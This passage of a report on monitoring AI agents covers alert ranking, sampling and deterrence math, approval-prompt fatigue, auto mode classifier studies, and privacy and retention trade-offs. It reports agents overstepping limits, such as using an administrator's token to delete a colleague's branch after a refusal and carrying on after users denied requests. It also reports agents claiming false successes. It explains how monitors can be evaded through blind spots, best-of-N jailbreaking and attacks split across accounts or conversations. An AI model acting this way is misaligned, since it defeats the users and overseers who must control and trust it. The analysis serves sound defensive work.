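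A deployer can also let software estimate the risk of each session. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for false successes, in which an agent reports that it has completed a task when it hasn't. When each method could flag 10% of sessions, a small statistical classifier found 72% of the false successes. The strongest language model acting as a judge found 13%, hardly more than the 10% expected from a random choice. The classifier took about a thousandth of a second per session, compared with four seconds for the language model. Half of the classifier's flags were wrong, and the paper recommends it only for choosing which sessions people should read.

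Security teams use a related method called risk-based alerting. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) describe the first systematic test of it. Their software ranks alerts, and analysts work down the list until their time runs out. An alert moves up the list if:

- the rule that triggered it has a high severity level
- many other alerts concern the same machine or user at about the same time
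- those alerts come from several different rules
- alerts of its type are rare
- it doesn't recur at regular intervals, as alerts caused by automatic tasks often do

In the clean-up session, a refused deletion, the opening of a file with credentials and a second deletion within minutes would each rank higher on such a list because of the others.

Uetz and colleagues used eight sets of alerts, mostly from test networks, to measure how often a randomly chosen real alert ranked above a randomly chosen false one. On average, this happened 72% of the time when alerts were ranked by severity alone and 92% when they were ranked by the five signs together. If flags from agent monitors could be ranked equally well, about 320 of 4,000 false alarms would rank above the average real violation, compared with 1,120 when ranked by severity and 2,000 in random order. A team that can read 500 flags a day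 would then find most of the violations the monitor had flagged, but a team that can read 50 might not.

Requiring two monitors to agree raises precision further. In the earlier example, a flag multiplies the odds that an action is a violation by *r ÷ f*, or about 208, which raises the probability from one in 10,000 to 2%. If a second, equally good monitor makes its mistakes independently, its flag would raise the probability to 81%, but requiring both flags would lower recall to 69%. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected 592 attacks with only two false alarms. Their method works on existing alerts, so it couldn't have found an attack that triggered none.

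A deployer can also wait for further signals before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses this approach as a response to the low share of hackers among users. Waiting is of little use if the first violation can't be undone.

Every method that uses risk to decide what to check depends on a good estimate of that risk. Auto mode, for example, treats most edits to project files as low-risk, but the stress test found many unsafe actions among those edits. In the table's example, the deployer catches less than 1% of the 20 daily violations outside the high-risk group. The 1% random sample can reveal mistakes in the risk estimate, but it would find one of those 20 violations only about every six days.

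### When the chance of detection deters

Monitoring can also prevent violations it would never have caught, if people expect it to catch them. Inspection theory, a branch of game theory, studies how an inspector with limited resources can discourage cheating. In its simplest form, a violator gains *G* if nobody notices and loses *F* if caught. With a detection probability *p*, the average result of a violation is (1 − *p*) · *G* − *p · F*. This is negative, so that the violation doesn't pay, when

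*p > G ÷ (G + F)*

Suppose an employee could use the company's agent to copy a client list worth $1,000 to him, but if caught would lose that gain and $9,000 in pay. He is deterred if the chance of detection exceeds 10%. If the monitor detects 83% of the violations it checks, the company would have to check just over 12% of actions. If it checked only 1%, the penalty would have to be about 120 times the gain to deter him.

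This reasoning may hold for many users, who have a job or an account to lose and can learn that the company checks. It works less well for someone who can open a new account within minutes, because *F* is then small. It also depends on penalizing the right people. At 2% precision, there are 48 false alarms for each violation caught, so a company that punished every flagged user would punish mostly innocent people, who would then have less reason to obey the rules. Somebody has to investigate before imposing a penalty, so the reviewers' load is again a problem.

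For AI systems, it is unclear what *G* and *F* stand for. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent only has to try something else. If that counts as losing nothing, *F* is zero, and no detection probability below 100% would deter the agent. The agent could even benefit from repeated attempts. With a 17% miss rate, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts gets through is 43%, which is presumably one reason auto mode stops the agent after three blocks in a row.

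A penalty can only deter a system that takes it into account. In the Hugging Face attack, the automated scorer apparently influenced what the agents did, but the chance that a person would later read their reasoning apparently didn't. Penalising violations during training may change how a model behaves even if the model doesn't weigh the risk of detection.

### Shared blind spots and known sampling rates

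The sampling formula assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but a monitor often misses the same kind of violation every time. For example, most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent. If an agent repeats a violation of that kind, the classifier will probably miss it again.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a monitor always catches 83% of the kinds of violation and never catches the other 17%. It would still have 83% recall on a varied test set. If an agent then commits the same violation ten times and the monitor checks every action, the formula gives a chance of detection above 99.9%. The true chance is 83%, because repeating a violation doesn't help a monitor that can't recognise it. With a 1% sample and 360 repetitions, the true chance is 81%, while the formula gives 95%. No number of repetitions can raise the true chance above 83%, and neither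 can a larger sample. To catch the remaining kinds, the deployer would need a second monitor that works differently, or a person who reads some of the sessions that the first one cleared.

The formula also assumes that violators don't adjust to the monitoring. Someone who knows that a company checks 1% of actions with 83% recall can work out that six violations carry a just under 5% chance of being caught, and may prefer one large theft to a hundred small ones. But as long as the company picks actions at random after they have run, knowing the rate doesn't reveal which ones it will check. A violator would gain more from knowing which kinds of action the company considers too harmless to check, because they could keep to those.

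## Approval prompts, interruptions and why users switch monitoring off

The developer whose agent deleted payments-retry could have chosen to approve every deletion by hand. The agent would then have asked about twelve merged branches in a row, and the right answer would have been yes each time. The next request would have differed only in the branch name, and the developer might well have approved it without reading it.

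Even diligent users can develop this kind of approval fatigue. When nearly every request is harmless, reading one almost never changes the answer, so busy people learn to read less. Suppose one request in 200 is dangerous, roughly the upper limit implied by Anthropic's test on ordinary actions, and users refuse 13.6% of the dangerous ones, the rate Anthropic later measured in an experiment. A user would then answer about 1,470 requests for each dangerous one stopped, which would take more than three hours at eight seconds each.

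Approval by hand can therefore be both disliked and weak, and the two faults multiply:

*share of violations stopped = share of violations that trigger a prompt × share of those prompts the user refuses*

Prompts stop fewer violations when annoyed users switch them off or tired users approve actions they should refuse. If a quarter of violations occur in sessions without prompts and users refuse 13.6% of the rest, people stop about 10% of all violations.

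### How often users approve and bypass prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. These rates don't necessarily mean that users were careless. If at most one action in 200 is a violation, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 99% of requests, and users who refuse 3% must often have another reason, such as a change of mind.

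Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Anthropic contrasts this with the 3% and takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. They may well do so, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user can reject a safe plan because it would take too long or solve the wrong problem.

What people do to avoid prompts is better evidence of how they feel about them:

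| Behaviour in Claude Code, as reported in August 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who have written their own rule allowing certain shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who have ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with prompts bypassed | 25% |

The share of users with their own rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic counts 5% that allow any shell command and another 43% of the kind that auto mode suspends, such as permission to run anything through Python. (It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules.)

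Bypassing prompts is sometimes reasonable, such as when the agent works in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable. But it also causes accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a decision. A few reports involved both problems. One of the inadequate prompts was a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because every report describes something that went wrong, these numbers don't measure how often bypassing prompts leads to harm.

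### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring attention directly requires planting a dangerous request and seeing who refuses it. Anthropic did this in a test environment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

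The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, which judged the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
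| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a person, 943 would have been blocked, or 89.6%. The human decisions would have added only about half a percentage point to what the classifier blocked alone. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They caught fewer, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. A deployer needs a second, different monitor to catch what the first one misses, and a person clicking through prompts is a poor candidate for that role.

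People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to make the swap. Fatigue within a session also can't be the main explanation for the low overall rate, because people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their daily work, or they may not have cared much about what happened to a test machine.

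There are other reasons to be careful with this result. Anthropic commissioned the study to evaluate its own product and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers had no code of their own to lose. The commands also suited the classifier, since anyone who reads a clearly dangerous command can recognise it without knowing the project. In Ji and colleagues' stress test, where whether an action was dangerous depended on who owned the item, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it checked. The developer in the clean-up session might have recognised a colleague's branch that neither a hired tester nor the classifier could have identified. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands either side blocked in the experiment.

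Still, to match the classifier's 89%, people working on their own projects would need to be more than six times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command. That seems implausible for someone answering dozens of routine prompts a day, but more plausible for an engineer who approves one change a week to a company's live database and will have to answer for it. Anthropic still recommends that people review such high-stakes changes. In March it conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

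### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model gave each session two scores from 0 to 10, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

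Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, so the percentages can't show which mode has more serious harm overall. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. The percentages would then mean about 6 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and about 7 in auto mode, making auto mode slightly worse. If the systems flagged equal numbers, auto mode would be much better. Auto mode sessions could plausibly attract more flags for minor reasons, such as running longer or including a blocked attempt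 that looks suspicious afterwards.

The users weren't comparable either. Auto mode was optional in May and June, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced or have given it different work. Careful users might also have kept manual approval for tasks where a mistake would be serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The comparison agrees with the experiment, but on its own it is weak evidence that auto mode prevents harm.

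### What independent researchers have found

People can do much better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and payments. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

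| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The person sets four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The conditions favoured attention because the day was short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the requests were worth questioning. Some of the approvals counted as failures may have been reasonable. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68%.

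The second row is a warning for anyone who hopes that fewer prompts will by themselves make people more careful. The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user and removed eight harmless ones, yet people blocked no more than before. (Claude Code's auto mode works differently, since it normally blocks a suspicious action without asking.)

The third method did worst. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was already waiting. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under this method, participants approved 133 when prompted. Some participants had said before the task that the agent should never take certain actions. They were later prompted about 56 such actions and approved 24. Yan's data can't show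 why this group approved more than the others, and no real money or privacy was at stake. But the group felt as much in control as the other participants did, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much a permission system stops.

Programmers describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all alike and "stopped caring". Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

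These answers are self-reported and probably flattering. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the results from Anthropic's testers, even allowing for the artificial setting. But the survey also suggests that attention varies with the request. More than three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Users who ignore routine prompts may therefore still stop at an unusual one.

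Research on other automated systems gives less reason to trust people's judgment when the stakes are high. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a review by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, including the experienced ones. This tendency to accept what a machine proposes is called automation bias. Approval prompts invite it too, because the agent has already chosen an action and the user only has to agree.

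The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The person must be able to intervene, have the relevant information, have the authority to overrule the system and want to reduce the risk. A programmer answering prompts on her own computer can usually intervene and has the authority to overrule the system. But a raw command often doesn't give her the information she needs, and a deadline can make her less willing to look for problems. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described having three hours to deliver some work and deciding to read nothing. In a company, the person may also have less authority in practice than the rules give her. The EDPS describes Polish employment advisers who could formally overrule an algorithm that sorted jobseekers but were too busy to do so often, and whose managers sometimes discouraged or forbade it.

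### Designing prompts that people will read

What users are asked to approve matters as much as how often they are asked. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates users who become more likely to approve with every prompt. Fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter. The fatigue is an assumption of the simulation, but it is consistent with the evidence from Yan's participants.

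Anthropic's personal agent Claude Duet, which appeared in October 2026, sorts actions by their consequences. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*, it asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes a file. It may not trade securities or move money between accounts, even if the user approves. The ban avoids a weakness of "ask" rules, because a tired user can't approve a banned action. Users may find it harder to live with the requirement to ask before every message, because an agent that drafts thirty replies a day would produce thirty prompts, nearly all for harmless messages.

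Asking users to approve a whole plan reduces the number of prompts and makes each one more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among the systems that do this, and notes that most current approval prompts show only the raw command on a single line. In the clean-up session, one prompt could have listed all thirteen branches, with a note that the team had merged twelve and that payments-retry held a colleague's unfinished work. The exception would have been much easier to notice there than in the thirteenth of a series of prompts.

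However, a plan can't cover what the agent doesn't foresee. The agent didn't know that the server would refuse the deletion, so its plan would not have mentioned an administrator's token. Even a developer who had approved all thirteen deletions would not have agreed to the use of that token. Plan approval therefore needs a check for departures from the plan, which software can run on each action without interrupting anyone.

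Prompts should also describe the effect of an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend saying whether the user can undo it and how, and reserving the strongest warnings for actions that can't be reversed. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. If they don't, the action goes ahead without a click. A countdown would suit deleting a merged branch, but not disclosing a home address.

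Researchers disagree somewhat about what software should learn from repeated approvals. Yan proposes that if a user keeps approving messages to one recipient, the system could suggest a standing permission for that recipient alone, which the user would confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or time pressure and shouldn't count as a preference. Yan's confirmation step partly answers this objection, but it adds another prompt, which the same tired user may accept without reading. Robb's "allow always" for his reply template shows how a standing permission can go wrong even when someone chooses it deliberately. Narrow, temporary permissions would limit the damage.

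When a monitor blocks an action, the agent should be able to look for a safer way, as in auto mode. A false alarm then gives the user little reason to switch the monitor off. But the agent may find another way that the user would also have refused. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees denied several requests from a coding agent, it stopped asking and carried on by other means. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusal. The researchers suggest letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A ban on deleting payments-retry by any means would have covered the second attempt with the token as well as the first.

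### Defaults

Many users never change their settings, so the default largely decides how they are monitored. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August, it also stopped charging these users for the classifier's computing, which removed one reason to turn auto mode off. Jeroen Vonk, a consultant who had already switched to auto mode, notes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it.

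The change mostly affects people who had kept the original setting and approved actions by hand. Users who had already chosen a different default might see a single message asking whether to switch, and nothing changed for those who had pinned a default. People who had set Claude Code to bypass all prompts could therefore keep doing so, although they had the most to gain from a check. An employer can reach them by enforcing the setting centrally, as the health company Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees. This ensures coverage but is little evidence of whether the employees would have chosen the setting themselves.

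On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. The safety figures in the announcement apply only to Claude Code, whose users can often read a command and restore a file from an earlier version. People who use the other apps to handle email or documents may be less able to do either. The announcement doesn't report how many users have switched back to manual approval since August, or how many now bypass checks altogether. Those two numbers would be the most direct measure of whether people accept the new default.

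## Privacy, retention and who may see the records

A developer who happily leaves auto mode on may still object to a company keeping a record of the session. The full log of the branch clean-up shows when the developer works, what they typed and which colleague left work unfinished. An agent that handles someone's email, calendar and bank account would leave a far more personal record.

### The surveillance objection

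Chan and colleagues argue that once agents act for people in many parts of life, information about the agents may amount to information about the people. For example, a log showing that an agent booked an appointment at a cancer clinic, moved a meeting to make room for it and told the user's sister contains information about a patient and her family.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across whichever apps the user connects. The company that runs such an agent can see information that used to be spread among many observers. A bank sees a customer's payments but not the emails that explain them, and an employer doesn't usually see what employees do in the evening. With enough apps connected, the company running the agent could follow one event from a doctor's email to the payment, and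 perhaps also read the agent's reasoning about what the user wanted.

Chan and colleagues add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because their activity passes through the deployer. To follow someone's affairs, a government would once have had to approach the bank, the phone company and the employer separately, but now it might need only the deployer. The deployer could also abuse the records, for instance to study a competitor that uses its agents. The deployer writes the usage rules, runs the monitor and closes accounts, so a user whom it wrongly flags may have nobody else to appeal to.

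The privacy objection is strongest against stored records that people can open. Stored text can leak later, a court can demand it, and the company's next owner can find a new use for it. The objection is weaker against software that checks an action and keeps no record of it, because the deployer has to process the text anyway to run the agent, and an automated check reveals nothing new to the deployer.

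### What a monitor loses without stored records

A real-time check can hold an action in memory, assess it and discard it. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that some cloud providers already offered business customers language models with real-time abuse monitoring but no logging. "No logging" could still mean that data was kept for a short time before deletion, 72 hours in Google's case.

A monitor without memory can't connect one request with another. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Suppose a check judges each variation separately and lets through 1%. After 300 attempts, the attacker has a 95% chance of at least one success. If the software suspends the account after ten blocked attempts, that chance falls to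 about 10%.

Suspending an account in this way requires only a counter and no stored text. But an attacker with 30 accounts gets 300 attempts again, and the provider would have to compare what the accounts sent to notice that they belong to the same attacker.

Other attacks contain no single request that a check would block. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security engineer might ask either question, and only the combination looks like preparation for a break-in. To detect the combination, the monitor must keep the text of the earlier conversation or at least a summary of it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst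 quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

How long records are kept also matters. OpenAI documented its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal within 54 days by searching old records. If a customer's agent had intruded in the same way and the provider deleted everything after 30 days, a search after that would have found nothing unless a monitor had flagged the session earlier.

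### Retention terms in late 2026

Zero data retention is a contract term under which the provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs. Anthropic offers it to eligible businesses, but on 9 June 2026 it made an exception for its most capable models. It now keeps those models' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform, including other companies' clouds. By late November, the list in Anthropic's *Covered Models* had grown to six, including Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available.

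By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. The company records every such access in a log that the reviewers can't change, monitoring them much as a careful deployer monitors its AI agents.

OpenAI kept zero data retention for its frontier models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, that it will not retain prompts or responses after processing a request. The two companies' terms differ more between kinds of customer than between the companies themselves:

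| Service | What the provider stores | Exceptions and options |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's strongest models, business use | Prompts and outputs for at least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties; temporary zero retention for some customers |
| Older Claude models, business use with zero retention | No prompts or outputs under the existing terms | Depends on the customer's agreement |
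| OpenAI's API with zero retention | No prompts or responses after processing | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, kept for manual review |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Conversations; deleted ones disappear from storage within 30 days | Up to five years without identities if the user allows training |
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Data under the user's existing settings | Zero retention not available |

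The five-year retention period in Anthropic's consumer terms covers only chats that a user starts or resumes after allowing training. Changing a setting in ChatGPT also mostly affects future chats. India TV's *ChatGPT Privacy Center rolling out soon* explains that turning off the training option doesn't remove existing chats, and that deleting a chat doesn't erase what the memory feature saved from it.

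Even under zero retention, some data may still be stored. Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, a summary of OpenAI's documentation, lists features with separate storage rules, such as saved conversations, files and batches of requests. Data sent to an outside service falls under that service's policy. This is a large exception for agents, which do most of their work through outside services. Even if the developer in the clean-up session had zero retention from the model's provider, the company hosting the code would still have a record of every deleted branch.

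### How business customers responded

The reaction to Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule is evidence of what organisations will accept, because some gave up a product they wanted. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the new models, and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions.

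Anthropic predicted in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that customers used to zero retention would dislike its retention rule, and that it might lose business if competitors didn't follow. It still called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI announced its alternative on 19 August, and Anthropic announced its own on 1 September, 84 days after the rule took effect.

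Willing's headline overstates the change. In late November, 30-day retention was still the default for Anthropic's strongest models, and the zero-retention option was temporary and limited to eligible customers' internal applications. Real-time classifiers still checked that traffic, and Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw the option.

The customers objected mainly to who held the data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the companies consulted generally understood why monitoring needs stored data and had long monitored their own staff for insider threats. But many had rules about who could see privileged legal papers or reports on drug safety. Eight members of a security group for large US financial institutions worked with Anthropic on the conditions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets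 your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, they asked who would hold the data and the encryption keys, what the automated review could see, and when a person might look.

Companies' refusal to use Anthropic's best model suggests that organisations will tolerate continuous monitoring more readily when the records stay with them. This is stronger evidence than the customer quotes in Anthropic's announcement, which all praise the result but were selected by Anthropic. We can infer little about individuals from it, because someone with a personal ChatGPT account can't negotiate as a bank can and can only change the available settings or leave.

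### Showing totals instead of conversations

Monitoring reveals less if software reads everything and people see only summaries of many conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, is an early example. A language model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. In the standard form, staff see the descriptions of groups large enough that no one person stands out.

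This works for common problems. If hundreds of coding agents started borrowing administrators' tokens, a group with that description could appear. The single agent that deleted payments-retry would be placed in a larger group about tidying code, or in a group too small to display. Hodoscope, the tool that maps agents' unusual actions, also groups similar summaries, but its reviewers can open the original commands. A summary system omits that step to protect privacy, so it can show that a problem exists but not who has it.

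Totals can also leak. If a company publishes the number of employees whose agents visited a cancer clinic's website, and the number rises by one on the day a new employee starts, everyone can guess why. *Differential privacy* prevents such guesses by adding random noise. Take two sets of records that differ only in one person's data. A method is differentially private if, for every possible result,

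*chance of the result with one set ≤ e^ε · chance of the result with the other*

Here *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) measures how much one person's data can affect the result. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. For a simple count of people, the standard method adds noise with a typical size (standard deviation) of about 1.4 ÷ ε.

Suppose a safety team receives a daily count of users whose agents borrowed somebody else's credentials, with ε set to 1. The noise is then about 1.4, so a jump from 40 users to 400 would be obvious. A change from none to one would not be, and no cleverer analysis could recover it. The definition itself sets a limit for an alarm based on this count:

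*recall for one violator ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate*

If the team accepts a false alarm on 0.4% of days, it can detect a lone violator at most 1.1% of the time. Auto mode's classifier, which reads the commands themselves, had the same false-positive rate and caught 83% of overeager actions. The rates aren't quite comparable, since one is per day and the other per action, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

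Continuous monitoring makes the trade-off harder, because the values of ε add up with every release. Thirty daily counts, each with ε at 1, have a total ε of 30, which guarantees almost no privacy. To keep the month's total at 1, the software would have to add noise of about 42 to each day's count. The jump to 400 would still be visible, but a rise from 40 to 60 would probably not be. Chan and colleagues suggest differential privacy for summary statistics, and it works well for that purpose, but it can't replace a monitor that has to find one particular violation.

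### Removing identities

A provider can also keep individual conversations but remove whatever identifies the user. OpenAI does this with a model called Privacy Filter, designed to detect information such as contact details, private dates, account numbers and passwords. OpenAI says it adapted a language model to label each piece of a text instead of writing new text, and trained it on public and synthetic examples. The model uses the words on both sides of each piece, which helps it distinguish "Jordan" the person from Jordan the country.

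Hundreds of outside contractors rate ChatGPT conversations to help OpenAI improve its models, according to a 404 Media investigation covered in Cnews.cz's *Vaši konverzaci s ChatGPT čtou stovky externích lidí*. Privacy Filter is supposed to remove personal data first, but OpenAI concedes that it can miss unusual identifiers. The contractors also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which may hint at where the person lives. The setting that allows this review is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts and off for business ones. These contractors rate the quality of answers and don't look for misuse, but filtered conversations could still expose personal details to a safety reviewer in the same way.

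Removing a name often doesn't make a record anonymous, because other details, such as a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job, can identify a person in combination. ChatGPT has about 900 million users. If a conversation reveals three unrelated details, each true of one user in 1,000, only about one user would fit all three.

The filter can also remove information a monitor needs. In the clean-up session, it would probably rightly delete the administrator's token from the command, but it would probably also delete the colleague's name from the notes on payments-retry, which might be the only sign that the branch belonged to someone else. Replacing each person's name with a fixed code would help, since a reviewer could then see that person A's agent had deleted person B's work. But fixed codes also link all of a person's sessions, and each additional session makes that person easier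 to recognise.

### Logs that the customer holds

The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in August and September keep the records complete, but the provider no longer holds them. In Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can store the activity data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of recent traffic for signs of problems such as stolen credentials or attempts to build cyber or biological weapons. It sends any flag to the customer, whose staff investigate.

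OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also searches for patterns across requests, using data stored by the customer or stored by OpenAI and encrypted with the customer's key. The customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the suspected misuse, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who appeals can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text. Gogia contrasts this with Anthropic's 30-day rule, saying that Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to keep the details of the case and the provider to keep the alert.

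Neither arrangement lets a customer opt out of monitoring. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, customers must store data that Anthropic's systems can search, but may apply their own retention policies. A company that kept only a week of data could presumably hide a slow attack from the monitor.

Customer-held logs work well when the customer wants to stop the violation. If a thief is using a bank's stolen credentials, the bank has every reason to act on the alert, and its staff can tell strange activity from normal work better than Anthropic could. If the customer's own managers are planning the attack, they mainly learn from the alert that somebody has noticed. OpenAI has some protection against this because it also receives a signal. Anthropic's announcement emphasises that flags go to the customer and doesn't make clear what Anthropic would learn from them.

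OpenAI's narrow signal makes mistakes harder to correct. A flag such as "cyberattack, high severity" looks the same whether a criminal triggered it or a security team testing its own network did. OpenAI can't read the conversation to find out, so it must either act on an uncertain flag or ask the customer, who might lie.

The customer also has to review the alerts. At the 2% precision in the earlier example of a million daily actions, its staff would open about 50 alerts for each real violation. A large bank has the staff for that, but a small law firm probably doesn't. Gogia concludes that zero retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. An employer that uses a high-risk hiring agent may also have to keep its own logs for six months under the EU AI Act, even if its provider deletes its records.

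The announcements give no recall or false-positive rate for either system, so only the companies' own statements support the claim that the systems detect misuse as well as ordinary retention does. In late November, OpenAI was still offering Private Safety Processing to only a small group of companies, and Anthropic's system was in beta for business customers.

### Processing in sealed hardware

A customer who holds the logs must still trust the provider while the model is processing a prompt. *Confidential computing* is meant to reduce the need for that trust. The processor keeps the data encrypted except inside an isolated area that the machine's operator can't inspect. Before sending any data, the customer's computer checks the provider's software through a process called attestation. The provider's hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key built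 into the chip. The customer's computer then checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. If somebody has added a program that copies prompts, the hashes won't match and the customer's computer won't send the data.

OpenAI began testing such a system, Private Inference, with a few customers on 25 November 2026. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that its protection depends on the attestation behind it, and that security researchers will look for gaps. OpenAI says the product is in alpha and has no published price.

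Monitoring is still possible on sealed hardware. A classifier can run inside the isolated area beside the model and send out only a flag, and OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing as a companion to Private Inference. The main drawback appears when something goes wrong. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of system, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because any change to the monitor changes the hash, so customers have to accept the new version before they can use it. As a result, the provider may not be able to add a rule against a new attack everywhere within a day of its discovery.

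The provider also learns less from its mistakes. Anthropic's researchers read the cases that auto mode's classifier had missed and found that it often treated a vague request as permission. A count of flags would not have shown them that the classifier had missed anything, or why. A provider could still study its own employees' sessions, or those of customers who volunteer, but those people may use agents differently from the customers who insist on sealed hardware.

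### Granularity and quantity

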